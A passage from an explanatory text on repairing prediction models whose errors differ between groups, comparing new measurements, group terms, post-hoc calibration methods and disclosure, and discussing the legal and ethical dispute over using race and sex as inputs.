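Shah and colleagues suggest genetic differences and exposures early in life as possible causes of the rest. They also warn that some apparently healthy participants may have had undetected lung disease. This again raises the question of which outcome the equation should predict. If air pollution in childhood had damaged the lungs of many people in one group, matching the equation to that group's average would remove the error gap, but the damage would then count as normal.

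## Choosing a repair and its costs

When an omitted variable has caused an error gap, an organisation can measure the variable, reduce the noise in an input that partly records it, add group membership to the model, correct the predictions afterwards, or keep the model and disclose its errors. This is a sensible order of preference. The first two options add information about each person, while group membership adds only an average for everyone in the same category. Cost, time and the law often rule out the better options.

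The table shows the results of several repairs in the two-group example. As before, errors within each group have a standard deviation of 12 when $X_2$ is missing, $X_2$ has a variance of 0.64 within each group, and each noisy reading has a noise variance of 0.8. The last column shows the average error for members of group A whose $X_2$ is 1, the average $X_2$ in group B.

| Added to the model | Mean error, group A | Mean error, group B | Mean squared error | Error for members of A with $X_2 = 1$ |
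|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.2 | +0.8 | 146.6 | +0.8 |
| One noisy reading of $X_2$ | −1.6 | +0.4 | 140.2 | +0.4 |
| Average of four noisy readings | −0.64 | +0.16 | 136.3 | +0.16 |
| Group membership | 0 | 0 | 144.0 | +4 |
| One noisy reading and group membership | 0 | 0 | 139.4 | +2.2 |
| $X_2$ itself | 0 | 0 | 133.8 | 0 |

Measuring $X_2$ lowers the mean squared error by 12.8, five times as much as adding group membership does. Group membership helps less because it can't predict differences between people in the same group, which account for most of the variation in $X_2$.

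### Measuring the missing variable, or measuring it better

A new measurement can improve predictions without closing the gap between groups. When Shah and colleagues added sitting height and waist circumference to their lung equation that omitted race, the average size of the error for Black participants fell by 13% in UK Biobank and 24% in NHANES. Adding race to the basic equation instead reduced that error more in both populations, as the earlier figures showed.

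The race term worked less well for people the equation had not been built for. UK Biobank has no Hispanic category, so the equations with race had to treat Hispanic participants in NHANES as "other". Adding race raised their average error by 22% to 36%, depending on which body measurements the equation included. For Asian participants, adding race cut the error by almost half in UK Biobank but raised it by 2% to 9% in NHANES, though that sample had only about 100 Asian participants. Unlike a body measurement, a racial category can cover different people in the two countries.

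An organisation can limit an expensive second test to people whose predictions are close to the decision threshold. If the threshold is 30, someone with a prediction of 70 probably doesn't need the test, but someone with a prediction of 28 might. The range for retesting should allow for the known group errors. In the two-group example, a member of group A with a prediction of 28 has an expected outcome of 31.2, so retesting only people with predictions above 30 would miss many members of A whose outcomes exceed 30.

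If the model already has a noisy record of the variable, more readings may be enough. In the two-group example, averaging $k$ independent readings of $X_2$ reduces the gap to $-4/(k+1)$, so the first few readings help most. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readings share, such as the error from an exam that tests the wrong material every time.

Khani and Liang suggest using repeated measurements to estimate the size of the noise and then removing its effect from the predictor. With one noisy reading, least squares gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 2 instead of the true 4. An analyst who knows the noise variance can restore the coefficient to 4, which brings both group mean errors to zero without using group membership. But the predictions then include the full noise in each reading, and the mean squared error rises from 140.2 to 146.6, the same as with no reading of $X_2$. The predictions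 are also too high for people with high readings and too low for people with low ones.

### Adding group membership

With group membership as an input, the model in the two-group example predicts $18 + 2X_1$ for members of group A and $14 + 2X_1$ for members of group B. The mean error in each group becomes zero. For a member of A whose $X_2$ is 1, the group-blind line, $14.8 + 2X_1$, over-predicted by 0.8. The new model over-predicts by 4 for the same person, because it predicts as if everyone in group A had that group's average $X_2$. For a member of B with the same $X_1$ and $X_2$, the new model's average error is zero.

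If $X_2$ is normally distributed within each group, the group term moves the prediction further from the expected outcome for about 31% of group A and closer for the rest. It also moves the prediction further away for about 45% of group B, though by at most 0.8. The group averages improve because the gains are larger than the losses, but predictions that were already close to correct can get worse.

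Khani and Liang prove a general version of this trade-off for linear models with noisy inputs. If the outcome is $\alpha + \beta z$ and the model has a noisy record of $z$ along with group membership, least squares gives group membership the coefficient

$$\lambda'\beta(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the groups' average values of $z$, and $\lambda'$ is the noise variance divided by the total variance of the recorded feature within groups. The error gap is then zero, but predictions for two people with the same $z$ and different group memberships differ, on average, by this coefficient. A group-blind model never creates such a difference, because it has no information about the group except through the recorded inputs.

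Adding group membership to a model can remove the error gap between groups but create a larger difference between predictions for similar people. In Khani and Liang's example with group averages of 1 and 4, the model without group membership has an error gap of 0.82. Adding group membership removes that gap, but two people in different groups with the same true value then get predictions that differ by 1.8.

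Some statisticians doubt that this comparison has a clear meaning for race or sex, since nobody can specify what one person would be like as a member of another group. Khani and Liang acknowledge the objection but reply that the comparison still helps in judging whether a decision-maker treats people differently when their relevant characteristics are the same. In practice, the model does not have the true values of those characteristics, so nobody could tell from its inputs which people are alike.

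The group term also becomes outdated when the groups change. If group A's average $X_2$ falls from 2 to 1, the group-blind line has no gap, as shown earlier, but the group-aware model still adds 4 for members of A. It therefore over-predicts for A by 4 and has no error for group B.

Refitting shrinks the gap gradually if the organisation keeps its old data. With one batch from before the change and $K$ equally large batches from after it, the group-aware model's gap is $4/(K+1)$, which is 2 after one new batch and 0.4 after nine. Khani and Liang prove that the gap shrinks at about this rate in a more general setting, and found the same pattern in their reweighted data. Discarding the old batch would remove the gap sooner but leave fewer people to fit the model to.

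### Correcting predictions after fitting

An organisation that cannot rebuild a model, perhaps because it bought the model, can still adjust the predictions. The simplest correction subtracts each group's mean error from its members' predictions. In the two-group example, this raises group A's predictions by 3.2 and lowers group B's by 0.8, which gives the same predictions as adding group membership to the model.

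The two repairs give different predictions when a recorded input acts as a proxy. In the version of the example where $X_1$ averages 2 higher in group A and is unrelated to $X_2$ within groups, the fitted slope is 3, but the outcome rises by only 2 per unit of $X_1$ within each group. Subtracting the group mean errors leaves the slope at 3, so the prediction is 1 too high for someone whose $X_1$ is one unit above their group's average. Refitting the model with group membership would correct both the group mean errors and the slope.

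The correction can also be wrong, because it is estimated from a sample. If an auditor estimates a group's mean error from $n$ people whose errors have a standard deviation of $s$, subtracting the estimate improves new predictions on average only if the true mean error is larger than $s/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 members of group A, that threshold is 2.4, so correcting a mean error of 3.2 is worthwhile, but correcting one of 2 would probably make predictions worse.

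Multiaccuracy algorithms extend this correction to groups that nobody has named. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, describe one that needs only a model's predictions and a modest sample of people with known outcomes. The algorithm trains a second, simpler model $h$ to predict the first model's errors. If $h$ finds a pattern, the algorithm adjusts the predictions and searches again, stopping when the remaining pattern is smaller than a chosen tolerance. In its simplest form, the step is

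$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) - \eta\,h(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Kim and colleagues multiply the prediction by $e^{-\eta h(x)}$ and rescale it instead. They also search separately among people with predictions above and below 50%, because false alarms and missed cases may have different causes.

If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the best step subtracts the group's mean error. This lowers the overall mean squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of its mean error. In the two-group example, correcting group A alone lowers it by 2.05, out of the 2.56 possible when the group is known. When groups overlap, correcting one can change another's mean error, so the algorithm may have to correct the same group several times. It must eventually stop, because every sufficiently large correction lowers the squared error, which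 cannot fall below zero.

Multicalibration algorithms limit each step to people whose current predictions lie in a particular range. In the earlier example, two groups had average errors of zero but were wrong in opposite directions at predicted risks of 10% and 40%. A multiaccuracy step for either group would change nothing, but a multicalibration step would raise group A's 10% predictions to 15%, and later steps would correct the other three combinations of group and prediction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the original multicalibration algorithm also only lowers squared error, though it produces a more complicated model.

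These guarantees are weaker with limited data because a step can correct an error that exists only in the sample. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the amount of data needed for multicalibration grows at least with the cube of the required precision, and with about the fourth power for standard correction algorithms. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about 8 times as much data at best, and about 16 times with the standard algorithms.

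### When these corrections help

Kim and colleagues tested their algorithm on recognising gender in photographs, a partly simulated medical diagnosis task, and income prediction. Accuracy improved for minority groups even though the algorithm did not receive group membership. This was possible because other features were correlated with membership. The two-group example has no such feature, so a correction that receives only $X_1$ would leave both groups' errors unchanged.

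Results from the largest deployment support using these methods, although they mostly measure overall accuracy. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. In each round, the software trains a set of small decision trees on people's features and current predictions, then adds the trees' output to those predictions. Because the current prediction is one of the inputs, the trees can find errors that occur only for certain people at certain predicted risks. The software stops when the error on held-back data stops falling, and it keeps the original predictions if the first round increases that error.

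On 24 of 27 models in live tests, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that applies one curve to everyone's scores. It also improved log loss, an accuracy measure for predicted probabilities, on 88.7% of more than 120 other models. These results show that the correction rarely makes a large commercial model worse, but they do not measure how much it reduces errors for a particular demographic group.

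In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five datasets of ordinary records, such as incomes and credit histories. They measured the calibration error in the worst-predicted of 10 to 20 groups. The algorithms usually brought no significant improvement for simple neural networks, but on mortgage data they reduced the worst group's error by 3 to 7 percentage points for several kinds of model.

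Models with poor overall calibration improved more, but a simpler method often worked nearly as well. On one medical dataset, a naive Bayes model had a worst-group error of 28.7 points. The original multicalibration algorithm reduced it to 10.4. Isotonic regression, which applies a single rising curve to everyone's predictions, reduced it to 12.2. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also found isotonic regression hard to beat.

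The 10.4 may come from replacing the naive Bayes model instead of repairing it. Hansen and colleagues report exactly the same results for the original algorithm on this dataset whichever of six models they started with. The likeliest explanation is that the best setting used all the training data for the correction and none for the model. This would also explain why accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5% when they started with a neural network. More generally, holding back data for a correction leaves less for training the model. On the mortgage data, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the data was used for the correction, but that setting lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

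On images and text, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, in one from 7 points to 2. But isotonic regression did better for one model that detects abusive comments, with an error of 3.2 points compared with 4.3 for multicalibration.

These results don't show that isotonic regression is enough to fix an omitted-variable problem. Like any adjustment of the overall calibration curve, it can't separate groups whose errors cancel. It did well in these tests largely because many of the models were miscalibrated for everyone. Hansen and colleagues also generally defined their groups from features in the data, so many of the models could probably learn the group differences during training. By contrast, correcting the group errors of a group-blind model with a missing variable requires either group membership or new information about individuals.

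### Keeping the model and disclosing the error

If none of these repairs is possible, or the gap is too small to justify them, the organisation can keep the model and publish each group's signed mean error with its interval. Users can then avoid decisions that depend on differences smaller than that error. In the two-group example, a college might interview applicants whose predictions fall within 4 points of its cut-off instead of rejecting them automatically.

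Disclosure still leaves the user to decide whether to use group membership. A doctor who knows that an equation's estimates are 3.2 too low for group A, and adds 3.2 for each of its patients, is applying the group correction by hand. If the doctor forgets to do this for some patients, the estimates may be less consistent than those from a group-aware model. Disclosure is most useful when the user can respond with another test or a closer look at the individual.

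### Why equal average predictions are a different aim

Some fairness methods require a model to give every group the same average prediction, but the groups' average errors can differ even then. In the two-group example, the line $14.8 + 2X_1$ already meets this requirement because $X_1$ has the same average in both groups. Its error gap is still −4 because the groups' average outcomes differ.

Forcing groups to have equal average predictions can widen an existing error gap. In the proxy version of the example, group A's average outcome is 8 higher than group B's, and the fitted line predicts a difference of 6, so the error gap is −2. Among straight lines in $X_1$, only a flat one gives the groups equal average predictions. Its error gap is −8, with mean errors of −6.4 for group A and +1.6 for group B.

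Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give the smallest possible cost of this requirement for a group-blind model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the groups' average predictions in the best model, $p_0$ and $p_1$ the groups' shares of the population, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs can explain. Removing the difference raises the mean squared error by at least

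$$\frac{p_0\,p_1\,\Delta^2}{R^2}.$$

In the proxy version, restricted to straight lines, the cost is $0.16 \times 36 / 0.5 = 11.52$. The cost is proportional to the square of the change, so halving the predicted difference has a quarter of the cost of removing it.

The same formula gives the increase in mean squared error from a more useful change, making the predicted difference match the actual one. Raising the predicted difference from 6 to 8 in the proxy version increases the mean squared error by $0.16 \times 4 / 0.5 = 1.28$. The resulting line has a slope of 4 and a mean error of zero in both groups, without using group membership as an input. However, the outcome rises by only 2 per unit of $X_1$ within each group, so the line over-predicts for people whose $X_1$ is high for their group and under-predicts for those whose $X_1$ is low. These errors arise because the line relies even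 more heavily on $X_1$ as a substitute for group membership. This repair is impossible in the original example, because $X_1$ has the same distribution in both groups.

Hounzinhin and colleagues study software that tutors students by predicting which questions they will answer correctly. In one neural network, removing the difference between groups raised the Brier score, the mean squared error for yes-or-no outcomes, by an average of 0.021. Although this increase looks small, the errors go in opposite directions for the two groups. The software overestimates how well students in the group that is behind will do, so it may give them exercises that are too hard, offer less help, and stop practice too early. Hounzinhin and colleagues argue that fairness should be judged by who receives help and whether any group is worse off as a result, and that accurately predicting a gap can help a tutor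 reduce it.

Organisations sometimes pursue a similar aim by removing every input that is correlated with group membership. In the proxy version, removing $X_1$ produces the flat line and its gap of −8. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing an input can be harmful even when the other inputs already contain all of its information. If a model has more inputs than training examples, many rules fit the data equally well, and removing an input changes which of them the training method selects. The new rule can predict better for some groups and worse for others.

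### The dispute over race and sex as inputs

The case for using race in medical predictions is that it can help doctors choose better treatments. The economist Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes a clinician who groups patients by their recorded characteristics and gives each group the treatment with the highest average benefit. Recording another characteristic, such as race, cannot reduce the benefit the clinician can achieve, and it increases that benefit whenever it would change a treatment decision.

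In the two-group example, suppose a treatment helps people whose expected outcome is below 26 and harms everyone else. At $X_1 = 5$, the group-blind prediction is 24.8, so a clinician would treat everyone with that value. But members of group A with that value have an average outcome of 28, so the clinician would not treat them if the model included group membership.

Opponents object to what race stands for and how medicine has used it, and Manski quotes several of their arguments. Cerdeña and colleagues wrote in 2020 that race-based medicine perpetuates disparities in care. That year, Vyas and colleagues reviewed race-adjusted tools in many fields of medicine and warned that many could direct attention and resources towards white patients. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that using race as a proxy for biological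 differences has led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They recommend that doctors instead consider structural racism and the social conditions that affect health.

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani replied in 2023 to four common objections to using race to predict illness: race is a social concept, not a biological one; nobody has shown that it causes the illness; using it may worsen inequities; and many people find it offensive. They consider the first two irrelevant because prediction needs only a statistical association. They treat the last two as empirical claims with little evidence. Nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to avoid the use of race, or how removing it affects the disparities that critics want to reduce.

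Briggs had partly anticipated this reply in 2022, accepting that the argument for using every variable associated with the outcome is hard to refute. But Briggs objected that race differs from other variables because it stands in for many others, some biological but many probably social or economic.

The reply doesn't fully answer this objection, because Manski's argument about association applies within a single population. If race is a proxy for other causes, its link with the outcome can change when the model is used elsewhere or when the groups' circumstances change. The lung equations with race did worse for Hispanic Americans, and Khani and Liang's result shows how a group term can preserve an old difference. But those causes still affect the outcome when race is removed from the model. Removing race therefore leaves a group error of its own, as it did in the kidney equations, and a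 new measurement such as cystatin C may be needed to reduce it.

More data could settle parts of the dispute. Researchers can test whether a race term still reduces errors in a new population, whether removing it changes who gets treated, and whether patients trust a tool less when it uses race. They can also check whether unequal treatment affects the recorded outcome. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that including race may make a model underestimate some groups' chances of admission from an emergency department. Admission depends on a doctor's decision, so a race term can reflect differences in how doctors treat patients as well as differences in need.

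Other parts would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is whether it is acceptable to give someone a less accurate prediction because of their group when this improves the average for that group. Another is whether a smaller disparity is worth some loss of average health. Manski's clinician gives no extra weight to equality between groups, so someone who does can reject the conclusion without being wrong about prediction.

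The answer may also depend on what the prediction is used for. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes predictions that help a patient choose a treatment from predictions that people want to come out a particular way, such as those used to grant loans, release prisoners or allocate donor organs. Using race to lower someone's chance of a loan harms that person, whereas a patient deciding whether to take a statin usually wants the most accurate estimate. An estimate of kidney function can serve both purposes, since doctors use it to set drug doses and to decide who gets specialist care.

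The lending audit is an example of the first kind of decision. Coots and colleagues estimated that a model with race and gender would approve fewer Black applicants and more women, lower approval rates by 0.5 percentage points for men, and raise them by about 1 point for the other racial and ethnic groups. They also estimated that it would raise interest rates for Black borrowers and men. Someone could accept these estimates and still oppose the change because it would make credit harder to get and more expensive for Black applicants.

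### What the law allows

US lending law makes this repair illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit *disparate treatment*, which includes intentionally basing a lending decision on race or gender. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have also read these laws as prohibiting *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice produces a significant disparity that the lender cannot justify. According to them, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification.

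A lender can therefore face legal risk whether or not its model uses gender. With a group-blind model, it may charge women more than their risk justifies, which could amount to disparate impact, but adding gender to correct the model would be disparate treatment. Courts had not yet applied the disparate-impact rules to algorithmic pricing when Coots and colleagues wrote. They suggest that a lender could look for other inputs that close the gap, but note that nobody knows which ones would work or how practical they would be to collect. Lenders also generally exclude close proxies for protected traits, which limits the search.

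The federal government has since moved away from the disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give enforcement of them low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither step permits a lender to use race or gender as an input.

US health law is less restrictive about inputs. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act does not ban race or sex from decision tools, but it requires healthcare providers that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these and certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A hospital can therefore keep a race term that it has good reason to use.

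Privacy law restricts the data an auditor needs, and the European Union's AI Act makes a limited exception. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not give them general permission to use ethnicity as an input.

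### Using group data to audit and using it to predict

An organisation can measure a model's errors by group without giving the model group membership as an input. US regulators do this when they use inferred race to check lenders. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* suggests that race may be more suitable for auditing than for prediction when the social factors behind it are missing from the data. If an organisation deletes group labels to make its model group-blind, it can no longer find any error gap the model may have between groups.

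Using group labels for an audit requires different safeguards from using them in a model. For an audit, analysts can keep the labels in a separate file, join them to the predictions only to calculate group errors, and report totals that identify nobody. A group-aware model needs each person's label at the moment of prediction, so the person has to disclose it or someone has to infer it, and a wrong label changes that person's result. In the two-group example, recording a member of group B as group A raises their prediction by 4.

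Corrections made after fitting can make it harder to tell whether predictions depend on group membership. An algorithm that subtracts each group's mean error uses group membership to predict, even if the original model never received it. An algorithm that uses group labels only while learning, and then adjusts predictions from the recorded inputs alone, is group-blind when applied. Before choosing a correction, the organisation therefore needs to know which data the software used during development and which it will require for each new person.
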